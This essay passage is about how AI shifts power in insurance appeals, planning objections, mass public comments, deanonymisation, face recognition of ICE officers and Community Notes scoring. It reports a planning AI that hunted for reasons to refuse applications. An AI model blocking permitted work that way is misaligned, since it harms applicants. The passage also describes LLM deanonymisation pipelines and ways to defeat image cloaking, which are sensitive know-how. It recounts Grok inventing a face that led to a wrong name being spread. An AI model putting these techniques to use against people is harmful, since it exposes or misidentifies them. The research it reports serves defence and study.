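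The formula may make insurers look more calculating than they are. Many refusals are correct, and others are honest mistakes. When an employer funds the plan, the employer keeps the savings. An appeal may also succeed only because the doctor sent a missing document, so Medicare Advantage's 80.7% doesn't prove that most of those refusals were wrong when the insurers made them.

Insurers have so far changed their practices mainly under political pressure. The Trump administration secured pledges from major insurers in 2025, and by April 2026 they said they had cut 11% of prior authorisations, according to Healthcare Dive. The marketplace refusal rate was about the same in 2024 as in earlier years, but those data are too early to show whether the new appeal tools have had an effect.

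Some companies are trying to prevent disputes instead. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, software from Optum identified missing information before a request was submitted. Optum reported 68% fewer refusals for missing information and 88% fewer appeals. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cautions that such projects are still narrow, and clearer paperwork won't resolve a disagreement over whether a patient needs a treatment.

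In an external appeal, someone who doesn't work for the insurer reads the patient's letter. The Commonwealth Fund suggests making all refusals eligible, which would remove one of the insurer's advantages, but reviewers would need much more capacity. New York's reviewers closed only about 7,900 cases a year in the study period. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) proposes AI that predicts which refusals deserve to be overturned, so that regulators can prioritize their cases. If developers trained it on insurers' past decisions instead of on law and medical evidence, it could send wrongly refused patients to the back of the queue.

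## Planning objections and public comments written with AI

Credit complaints, lawsuits and insurance appeals mostly seek a decision about one person, while an objection to a block of flats or a comment on a pollution rule tries to change a decision that affects a whole neighbourhood or region. Officials learn from both what these letters say and how many arrive. AI can improve what the letters say, but it makes their number much less reliable as evidence.

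### What officials learn from public comments

Governments invite comments partly because the public knows things that officials don't. A neighbour may know that the lane beside a building site floods every winter. One letter is enough to tell the council, and it doesn't matter whether an LLM drafted it, as long as the lane really floods. If AI helps someone who would have struggled to write that letter, the council makes a better decision.

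The number of letters gives officials a rough idea of how many people care, and how much. If objecting takes an evening, 200 letters suggest that at least 200 people cared enough to give up an evening. The same 200 letters suggest much weaker feeling if each takes two minutes, and they may be evidence of almost nothing if one person can send them all under different names.

Letters can become much weaker evidence of broad opposition to a scheme when AI helps small groups write them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that broad opposition would produce 200 letters 60% of the time, and a small group of opponents would produce that many only 3% of the time. Receiving 200 letters then multiplies the odds that opposition is broad by 60/3, or 20. If AI lets the small group produce 200 letters 50% of the time, receiving that many multiplies the odds by only 60/50, or 1.2.

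### Objections for £45

The best-known English tool is Objector, which launched in late 2025. It scans a planning application for grounds to object and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. If it finds valid grounds, the user can pay £45 for a toolkit of letters, reports, speeches and videos, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Its founders, Hannah and Paul George of Kent, estimated that they spent hundreds of hours on the planning process while opposing plans to convert a nearby building into a mosque. *SB 1159* (2026), a briefing for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes The Guardian's account of how they came to build the tool.

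A rival service, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for a letter, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. For larger schemes, Objector also offers a £249 option that neighbours can fund together. Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?* reports growing evidence that residents also use ChatGPT to produce many objections to a single application, varied enough that the council won't dismiss them as duplicates.

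English councils have to decide planning applications on "material considerations", such as traffic, design and whether a scheme complies with local policy. A fall in nearby house prices doesn't count and, in principle, neither does the number of objectors. An AI tool that helps a homeowner object on drainage policy instead of house prices could therefore make the letter much more useful, as long as the policy it cites is real. But elected councillors decide many contested applications, and they may find 300 angry letters hard to ignore.

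Councils in England have told the Planning Advisory Service, which supports their planning departments, that they are receiving more AI-written letters, and that some are far too long or cite invented policies and court cases. In response, the service published *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, which includes instructions for chatbots. Under these instructions, a chatbot should admit when it can't confirm a policy, keep an objection to a planning application to 800 to 1,000 words, and refuse to encourage automated mass submissions. Councils can adapt the guidelines and put them on their websites, but chatbot makers don't have to follow them.

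The Planning Advisory Service doesn't give numbers, and the most striking figures for 2026 cover complaints to public bodies in general, not just planning. An association of local government lawyers said that most complaints had become ten times as long as before and that the longest ran to about 200 pages, according to a Guardian report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). Some public bodies have introduced word limits or fixed templates, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. None of this shows how many planning objections AI wrote, or whether councils have refused more homes because of them.

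The government is also building AI for the officials who process applications. *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026) reports that Google Cloud won a £6.9 million contract in February 2026 and that the resulting tool, PlanAssist, has been on trial in Camden, Barnet and Dorset. The title refers to a system from an unnamed Californian company that was bidding for the contract. Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, was advising the company when it ran three or four applications through its system. He said that the system looked for a problem and then treated it as a reason to refuse. Kiely didn't suggest that this system was PlanAssist. A tool with that tendency would give every objector an unintended advantage.

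Some people in local government think that councils can keep up. One, quoted in The MJ, a magazine for council managers, doubts that costs will rise if councils use AI agents to cut their own paperwork. The Developer's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* warns that developers may be adding to that paperwork by submitting applications with long, AI-written design statements full of false precedents. The article is mainly about fake objections. It reports that police traced one set to a single person through internet addresses, and were looking into two more cases that involved AI.

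### Neighbours, developers and people who need homes

Hannah George says that Objector "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant. The surveyors' body RICS makes much the same point in its journal, saying that AI has narrowed the gap between applicants, who had professional advice, and residents, who didn't. If a developer with a large budget wants to build a tower overlooking someone's garden, AI gives the weaker party a relative gain, as it did for the tenant with the broken heating.

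Some applicants are households or small groups rather than large developers, though. Barnet Council has householder applications, which residents submit for their own homes, in mind as the first use of the government's new tool, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). People can buy the same £45 objection against the family next door as against a national housebuilder. A congregation that wants to open a mosque may also have less money than the neighbours who oppose it.

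The people who lose the most when a block of flats is refused usually don't write in, because they don't know they would have lived there. Suppose a developer proposes 40 flats, each worth £10,000 more than its rent or price to the household that gets it. If 2,000 households are looking for a home nearby, each has a 2% chance of getting a flat, which is an expected gain of £200. The 60 neighbours each expect to lose £2,000 in light and quiet. In total, the scheme is worth £400,000 to the people who need homes and costs the neighbours £120,000.

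Suppose that one letter changes the chance of approval by one percentage point, and that this change is worth £20 to a neighbour but only £2 to a household looking for a home. If a letter takes £100 worth of time, nobody has a financial reason to write. If a chatbot cuts that to £10, the neighbours start writing but the households looking for homes still don't. Both groups have the same chatbot, but it helps the group whose members each have more at stake, even though the other group has more at stake in total.

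The British government wants 1.5 million new homes, and eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* describes the objection tools as a threat to that target. The example above supports this worry, but it leaves out objections that improve a scheme, such as a warning that new flats would flood. Neighbours who rent also have reasons to object, particularly if a developer wants to demolish their homes. The danger is greatest where a council responds to the number of letters, because that number reflects who already lives nearby.

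### The campaign against California's clean-air rule

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on two rules about gas heating. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters, and charged manufacturers a fee on gas ones. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

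The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but a single campaign against the rules sent it more than 20,000. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Who paid for the campaign is still unclear. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says Klink raised the money but doesn't name the client. Klink later ignored the Los Angeles Times's questions about who paid and how much. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, which gives it a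 motive as well as a connection to Klink. But California Strategies has more than 100 clients, and the connection doesn't prove that the gas company or Sempra funded the emails.

Clevinger says CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database of "advocates". On these figures, about 4% of those contacted sent a message. Even if all of them were sincere, they made up about one in 850 of the district's residents. Klink recalls CiviClick telling him, "these are the results that we guarantee". If a company can promise the number of comments before anyone has written one, the board can learn very little about public opinion from that number.

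The staff had reasons to doubt that all the senders were sincere. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the agency therefore contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the comments and three said they knew nothing about them.

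The check found three fakes among five replies, which is too few to establish how common fakes were. Depending on how many of the 167 people who didn't reply had written their own comments, the share of fakes in the sample could be anywhere from under 2% to almost 99%. The agency called the result inconclusive. Supporters of the rules later put the names online in a searchable database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, so that residents could look for their own. The database also identifies a second firm, Swing Strategies, as a major source of bulk comments.

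It isn't certain that AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, acknowledges that it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied that the campaign used any, although CiviClick does offer clients AI that personalises messages. A Sierra Club campaigner doubts the denial. Politicians and advocates have nevertheless repeated the story as fact. A group of local government associations exaggerated it, telling California legislators that "many" people had disowned their comments when the agency had heard from three.

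The effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and the rules would have passed if two members had changed sides. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue the district. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances. Klink credits CiviClick with "the ultimate difference", in an article that also advertises it.

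The case still shows that a tool for civic participation can serve whoever pays for it. The software makes it easier for a resident to write to an obscure board, but the client chooses the issue, the message and the half-million people who receive it. The sponsored article presents the campaign as the underdog. Whether that was fair depends on who the client was, which the board didn't know.

### What language models add to an old trick

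Paid imitation of public support, often called astroturfing, is older than LLMs. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal, run through a nonprofit whose members included AT&T and Comcast. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of those firms made the supporters up, according to the report's findings in Common Dreams (2021). They fabricated 8.5 million comments, at about 50 cents each. A teenage college student in California, who favoured net neutrality, apparently submitted another 7.7 million on his or her own,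 according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Both an industry and an individual could therefore submit millions of comments before LLMs.

LLMs make copied comments harder to recognise. If 20,000 emails use ten templates, software can group them by shared wording, leaving an official ten letters to read. If every email is worded differently, reading them at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours. CiviClick advertises "auto-randomizing" messages with unlimited subject lines and texts, according to Futurism. An agency could use its own LLM to group the emails by argument, which would save most of the reading, but it still wouldn't know whether the arguments came from 20,000 people or one consultant.

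If a consultation has tick boxes, people can submit fake responses without writing any text. The British government received 118,756 responses in 2023 to a consultation that included plans to restrict disposable vapes, and it identified 76% as fraudulent. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a press account of the University of Edinburgh study that described the fraud. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. Almost all the fakes seem to have opposed them. If all of them did, counting them would have cut apparent support to about 19%.

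### Other ways to find out what people want

California tried to address the problem with SB 1159, signed in September 2026. Under the law, AI systems don't count as "persons" or "members of the public" in the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. People can still use AI for their own comments if they don't send more than a person ordinarily would. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person took part, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

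That ban might not cover the campaign that inspired it. If Clevinger is telling the truth and CiviClick didn't use AI, any forged names would fall under older laws. The new law also lets agencies check for AI with tools that large developers must provide. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes those tools as detecting AI-made images, audio and video, and most public comments are text.

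The air district is considering requiring human verification for every comment, according to the American Planning Association's Planning Magazine. Identity checks like this would make it much harder to use a stranger's name, but they wouldn't stop a company from paying to recruit real people. They would also shut out some of the people with the most to fear. A tenant may not want her landlord to find her comment on the public record, and an undocumented immigrant may not want to show identification. California's open meetings law lets people speak under an alias, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy told legislators that sorting real comments from fake ones would probably violate commenters' privacy. The zero-knowledge proofs that Buterin favours could let residents prove where they live without giving a name, but residents would still need a document to base the proof on.

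As a lighter check, an agency could email each sender a link to confirm the comment, much as the CFPB now verifies phone numbers. Most people could do this in a few seconds, but it would burden those who share an email account, rarely read it or take an official message as a sign of trouble. Only 3% of the people the air district contacted replied, so an agency that waits too long before asking could lose most of its genuine comments too.

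Agencies could also stop counting comments and weigh only the reasons in them, as English planning law already expects. Sending the same argument 20,000 times would then achieve no more than sending it once. This would be harder for people who lack the time or confidence to write in terms of policy. An honest drafting tool helps these people most, and a ban on AI would take that help away. But the weight of some reasons depends on how many people they apply to. "I can't afford a new heater" is a minor point if it applies to 50 households and a very serious one if it applies to a million.

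A random sample measures how many people hold a view far better than a count of emails does. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would estimate the share who opposed the heating rules to within about three percentage points, however many emails a consultant sent, provided the people chosen answered. People who work nights, care for children or doubt that their opinion matters are more likely to decline, so a representative sample needs repeated invitations, translation and, for anything longer than a questionnaire, pay and childcare. Structured deliberation, in which participants hear evidence and discuss it before answering, takes even more of their time.

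A sample would also probably miss the one neighbour who knows about the flooded lane, so an agency has good reason to keep accepting comments from anyone as a source of information and to use a sample to judge how many people care. In a planning dispute, the council could draw the sample from the whole area where people are looking for homes, so that it would include some of the households that might live in the 40 flats.

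## Hiding from surveillance and using it to identify officials

An undocumented immigrant who won't show identification to comment on a rule can still discuss it online under a made-up name. Until recently this gave most people enough protection, because identifying the person behind an account took a skilled investigator hours. LLMs can now do it in minutes for a few dollars. Face recognition has made it similarly cheap to identify people in photographs and video, and activists have used it on the masked officers who arrest immigrants. Cheap identification therefore threatens both immigrants and officers, but the government has far more cameras, records and legal powers than immigrants or activists do.

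### How well LLMs identify anonymous accounts

Deanonymisation means working out who is behind an anonymous account, text or face. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers already knew who these users were because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. An LLM removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to name each person from a summary of what was left.

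The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the others. Its recall (the share of people it identified correctly) was 67%, and its precision (the share of its answers that were correct) was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers avoided unmasking anyone who was actually anonymous on Hacker News or Reddit. They did test the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine and probably misidentified two others.

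In larger tests, the task was to find the same person's profile among thousands. LLMs summarised the clues in people's posts, a search found similar profiles, and LLMs compared the best candidates, giving no answer when confidence was low.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
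| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer posts | 10,000 | – | About a third |

An older statistical method found only 0.1% of the Hacker News accounts at either level of precision. Few people could be identified from their film tastes unless they had written a lot. Among users who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places, recall at 90% precision was 48%, compared with 3% for those with only one film in common.

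These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Someone who links a forum account to a CV isn't trying to hide, and is likely to leave more clues than someone who is. Every person in these tests also had a true match among the candidates, which an attacker usually can't count on. If *m* is the share of people who have a match, then

precision = *mr* / (*mr* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*),

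where *r* is the share of those people the attack identifies correctly, *w* is the share it misidentifies, and *f* is how often it names someone when there is no match.

Lermen and colleagues calculate that one version of the attack would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That requires the false-alarm rate, *f*, to be no higher than about one in a million. But they tested only 5,000 people without a match, too few to measure such a low rate. Even with no false alarms among those 5,000, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

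The study is therefore much better evidence of danger to someone an attacker already knows is, say, on the staff of one company than of danger to every anonymous account at once. AI companies could try to make their models refuse this work, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

### Rewriting text to reveal less

An LLM that is good at spotting clues to personal facts about a writer can also help remove them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), one LLM guessed personal facts about a writer, and another rewrote the parts of the text that revealed them. The first LLM then guessed again from the new version, and the cycle repeated.

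One of their examples is a comment by someone who walked over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The left shark was a clumsy dancer in a shark costume who became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the comment reveals where the writer lived. Ordinary anonymisation software looks for details such as names and addresses, so it finds nothing to delete in this comment.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 to guess facts such as age, occupation and location. GPT-4 was right 86.7% of the time on the original text, 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked the identifying details, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. Rewriting worked best on precise details. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in only 1.3% of cases, but the country in 46%. In a study, 50 participants found the rewritten comments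 far more readable than the masked ones.

Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. For example, a model may guess that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman even after every direct reference to her sex has been removed. Staab and colleagues warn that text that hides personal details from GPT-4 may not hide them from a stronger model, or from someone who already knows something about the writer.

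Neither study tested the 2026 attack on rewritten text. Rewriting might defeat it, but the attack doesn't depend on a fixed list of facts. A user could hide her age, job and city and still give herself away by discussing the same ten films under two names. To prevent that, the software would have to make her opinions about the films vaguer, even though she was posting to share them.

Rewriting also comes too late for old posts. Even if the user deletes them, other people may have kept copies, which contain the clues she left before she knew software could use them.

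### Disguised photographs

Face recognition software identifies people in photographs by turning each face into a list of numbers and looking for faces with similar lists. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a tool that makes small changes to the pixels of a photograph before its owner posts it. The changes are barely visible, but they make the software's list of numbers more like someone else's. If a company builds its database from these "cloaked" pictures, its software will link the person's name to the wrong list of numbers and should then fail to recognise them in an ordinary photograph.

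In the Chicago team's experiments, Fawkes protected people more than 95% of the time, and it worked every time against the commercial services they tried. But in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explained why this protection tends not to last. The user has to alter a picture before posting it, and those changes have to fool every later model. A company that has collected the picture can wait for better software. It can also download Fawkes, use it on some pictures of its own and train a model to recognize faces despite the changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that both approaches worked.

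An update to Fawkes can't protect pictures that someone has already copied. If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody finds a way around a particular disguise, the chance that it still works after ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A picture that someone posts at 18 could easily stay online for much longer than ten years.

Glaze, a later tool from the same laboratory, protects artists by altering a digital painting so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. In 2024 a team that included two of the researchers who had tested Fawkes found that simple methods, such as enlarging the picture with ordinary AI software, could remove much of the protection. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, a system that learns to detect this kind of alteration and remove it. Glaze can still make copying more trouble, which may be enough for an artist if the copier has plenty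 of unprotected work to use instead, but a person hiding from the police can't rely on the police losing interest.

Cloaking was never much use against governments. It works by corrupting the pictures that a tracker collects, but a passport office takes its own pictures, which aren't cloaked.

### Keeping questions from the AI provider

The rewriting tool creates another risk, because the user has to show it the text she wants to disguise. If the LLM runs on a company's servers, the company may be able to read the original, and a court may be able to order the company to hand it over. The same is true when a tenant asks a chatbot about her landlord or an immigrant asks about a visa.

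One solution is to run an open-weight model at home, as in the personal assistant Buterin wants for privacy. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B, an open-weight model, came close to GPT-4 at anonymising text, and that all the local models they tested did better than the Microsoft tool. A model of that size needs expensive hardware, but smaller ones run on an ordinary computer.

The user still has to trust the computer and the program that runs the model. If the program searches the web, the search company sees the queries. The arrangement also offers little protection against someone who can seize and unlock the computer, which officials are more likely than most people to be able to do.

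The other solution, confidential computing, lets a company run the model without being able to see what users type. The server's processor keeps the program's memory encrypted, so even the people who run the server can't read it. Before the user's device sends a question, the processor sends it a statement identifying the software that is running, signed with a secret key inside the chip. If the statement matches software that the company has published for inspection, the device encrypts the question so that only that software can open it. Apple has used a similar system since 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone.

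This requires users to trust the chip instead of the AI company's promises. Somebody competent must also have inspected the published software, and the machine must be physically secure. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from systems based on Intel and AMD chips, using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory. An attacker with such a key could forge the signed statement. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is beyond most criminals. But the company that owns the building has access, and a government might be able to demand it.

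Both arrangements can also leave traces outside the model, such as a payment or a record that someone connected to the service. They are still a large improvement for an ordinary user, whose main risk is probably that a company will keep her conversations and later leak them, sell them or hand them over.

### How ICE List named masked officers

In June 2025, as the US government increased deportations, the Irish activist Dominick Skinner founded ICE List, a website that names employees of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers often wore masks during arrests. Ng reported in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* (2025) that Skinner and volunteers had identified at least 20 masked officers. By then the site had published more than 100 names in total.

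The volunteers started with a screenshot from a video of an arrest. If at least 35% of the officer's face was visible, an AI tool generated a guess at the whole face. The volunteers put this image into face search engines such as PimEyes, which often led them to social media profiles. Skinner said about 60% of the results were wrong, and that volunteers checked each match in another way before publishing a name.

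That check has to be very good. Suppose the searches produce 50 matches, 20 right and 30 wrong. If the volunteers accept all the right ones and catch 90% of the wrong ones, they publish 23 names, three of which belong to people who weren't there. Skinner didn't say how often the check failed.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Ng that searching with an artificial face is unreliable no matter who does it. A 2019 study from Georgetown Law found that US police departments had done something similar, running altered photographs and artists' sketches through face recognition to find suspects.

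An incident in January 2026 showed the risk of using AI to identify officials without any check. After an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the image Grok appears to have produced then spread with the name Steve Grove. Hany Farid, a digital-image expert at Berkeley, told NPR that such software tends to invent facial details, so a clear picture may look nothing like the real person.

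The name was wrong. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that it belonged to a gun shop owner in Missouri. *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (Thompson, 2026) points out that it also belonged to the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the newspaper that identified the officer as Jonathan Ross. ICE List wasn't responsible for this mistake, but anybody with a chatbot could repeat it.

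Face recognition also accounts for only part of what the public has learned about these officers. By January 2026 ICE List had about 2,000 names. *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that a week after the shooting, an employee of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, gave Skinner details of roughly 4,500 more people. In October hackers released 41,191 of the department's records in an archive called Icepick. *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the archive listed people's names, work emails, phone numbers and internal groups, some with labels such as "Undercover Operations". The employee and the hackers exposed far more people than the roughly 20 that volunteers had identified from video by the time of Ng's report.

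### Safety, accountability and the law on masks

ICE says its officers wear masks for safety, because activists publish their names and people then harass or attack them and their families. The Justice Department has described an "unprecedented wave" of harassment and violence against federal officers. Skinner says he publishes names without home addresses and discourages people from going further. But he accepts that people can use a name to find the rest, because companies sell personal information about most Americans.

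The figures on assaults are less clear than officials suggest. *Can States Prohibit Federal Law Enforcement from Masking on the Job?* (Lavender, 2025) discusses data that a Fox News journalist attributed to the Department of Homeland Security. They show 79 assaults on ICE officers in the first half of 2025, up 690% from 10 in the same period of 2024. But the number of officers and arrests had also risen a great deal, and the department may have begun counting milder incidents. The government hasn't published data that connect the assaults to officers being named. The fear may still be justified, and an officer who worked undercover has an obvious reason to worry about Icepick.

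Opponents of masks argue that people who can't identify an officer will find it very hard to complain about him or sue him. In March 2025, six ICE officers in masks and ordinary clothes arrested a Tufts University student and put her in an unmarked car. A bystander couldn't easily have told whether they were officers. Lavender also mentions the argument that masks encourage people to publish officers' names, because they see no other way to hold officers to account.

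A visible badge number would partly address both concerns. It would let the agency or a court identify the officer who made an arrest, without revealing the officer's name to everyone with a phone. It would fail if the agency refused to look up the number or ignored the complaint.

California passed two laws along these lines in 2025. One banned most masks for local and federal officers, and the other required officers out of uniform to show their agency and badge number. In February 2026 a federal judge, Christina Snyder, blocked the mask ban for federal officers. She found that they could do their jobs without masks, but that the law unfairly exempted state police, according to the Daily Journal. She let the badge rule stand, but an appeals court blocked it in April (Knothe, 2026, *United States of America v. State of California et al*). In November Snyder permanently barred California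 from enforcing either law against federal officers (Velie, 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*).

New Jersey, Connecticut, Oregon and Washington banned law enforcement officers from wearing masks in spring 2026. Washington's law also lets people sue if a masked officer detains them unlawfully. New York followed in May, but in August a judge blocked its rules for federal officers. According to KSL's *Judge rules New York can't ban federal agents from wearing face coverings*, she wrote that the case was about the Constitution, which bars states from regulating federal law enforcement, and not about whether transparency was a good idea. States can still require their own police to be identifiable, but federal officers prompted most of these laws.

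Only Congress can clearly settle the matter for federal officers. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, co-sponsored a bill to make immigration officers identify themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban publishing a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation. Blackburn opposes the public's use of face recognition on ICE officers but supports its use by police. Peters has concerns about both uses. When Ng reported on the bills, no proposal to limit the public's use of face recognition had gained momentum, and ICE List's method was legal.

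### Who gains from cheap identification

ICE has a much better version of the same tool. Its Mobile Fortify app lets an officer identify people by taking their fingerprints or pointing a phone camera at them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A related app for local police who work with ICE compares faces with more than 250 million government records, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Skinner's volunteers have to guess what the covered part of a face looks like, and then depend on the person having posted a picture somewhere.

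Officials also have more ways to check an uncertain match. They can stop the person, take fingerprints or order a website to hand over account records. They don't always check carefully, and a mistake can put the wrong person in detention. But a volunteer whose search is wrong 60% of the time has no comparable way to check the result. The rulings on masks add to this imbalance by letting federal officers hide their faces while scanning other people's.

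Citizens have some advantages too. Many people film arrests, and a few government employees may leak records. Skinner lives in the Netherlands, where US law is hard to enforce. After the October leak, ZeroFox, whose ICE contract has been worth about $13 million so far, demanded that internet companies remove Icepick. The site's web address stopped working and Bluesky blocked links to it, but an Icelandic host refused to take it down, and it returned at a new address. The government can't recall the leaked records, just as ordinary users can't recall their old photographs. Masks may also protect officers less over time, since software available in 2035 could identify an officer whose face is half covered in a 2025 video.

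It is unclear whether naming officers has led to any discipline or stopped any wrongful arrests. ICE List has sent photographs and video to New York's attorney general, and journalists have used the leaked records to report on ICE staff who work with military commands. This could lead to a check on the department, but publishing a name, like filing a complaint, does not itself provide relief.

LLMs help governments identify the people behind anonymous accounts mainly by letting them do it at scale. Police who want to identify one critic can often get a court order, so an LLM adds little. But at $1 to $4 each, an agency could try to identify 100,000 critics for at most $400,000, about 3% of what ICE's contract with ZeroFox has been worth. It wouldn't need a court order or a website's cooperation. Many of the identifications might be wrong, but the people named could still be harmed.

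The largest relative gain may go to people who previously had no investigators or legal powers, such as abusive former partners, scammers and small employers trying to find out who wrote a bad review. The technology spreads power to these people, but they often use it against people weaker than themselves.

Better disguises can't reverse most of this, because other people already have the old posts and pictures. Limits on collecting and selling data would help more. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites restrict bulk downloads of users' posts, which would make large searches harder while leaving each post readable. Laperruque wants people to be able to have their personal information removed from the internet. That would protect an officer's home address better than a mask does. It would also protect the immigrant's address, at least from people outside the government.

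## AI fact-checking on X

X users who want to check a rumour, such as the false name that spread for the ICE officer in Minneapolis, can wait for a correction from Community Notes, which volunteers help to write and rate, or ask the site's chatbot, Grok, which usually answers within seconds. Both tools can contradict people with enormous audiences, whom ordinary readers could once do little to challenge. But Elon Musk controls both X and xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company that makes Grok, so whether the tools spread power depends partly on how easily he can change what they show people.

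### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors propose short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply displayed the notes with the highest average, the side with more raters would usually win. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, described an algorithm that looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating as

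predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from past ratings alone. It finds the numbers that best reproduce those ratings, so people who tend to agree get similar viewpoint estimates. If one side rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, differences in viewpoint explain most of the pattern, and the note gets a low helpfulness score. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note needs a score of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

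Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. The overall mean rating is 0.2, and no rater is unusually lenient or harsh.

| | Left's rating | Right's rating | Average of all 100 | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Note A has the higher average, but only note B reaches 0.40.

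X runs the real calculation every hour on about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). Each note starts as if about nine people had already given it zero credit, so a handful of early fans can't get it displayed. Note B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40 if its raters were evenly split between the two sides. As a side effect of the method, one more "helpful" rating from somebody who shares a note's viewpoint can lower its score. X has added other safeguards, including a limit on how one-sided a note's viewpoint can be (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026), and note A would fail that test too.

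Agreement across political lines doesn't guarantee that a note is true, and a correct note that one side rejects will stay hidden. The notes that do appear seem to be fairly accurate, though. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate. In other studies they cite, a displayed note cut reposts by 46% and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Notes are therefore a check on even powerful authors, but only when they are displayed.

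### AI note writers

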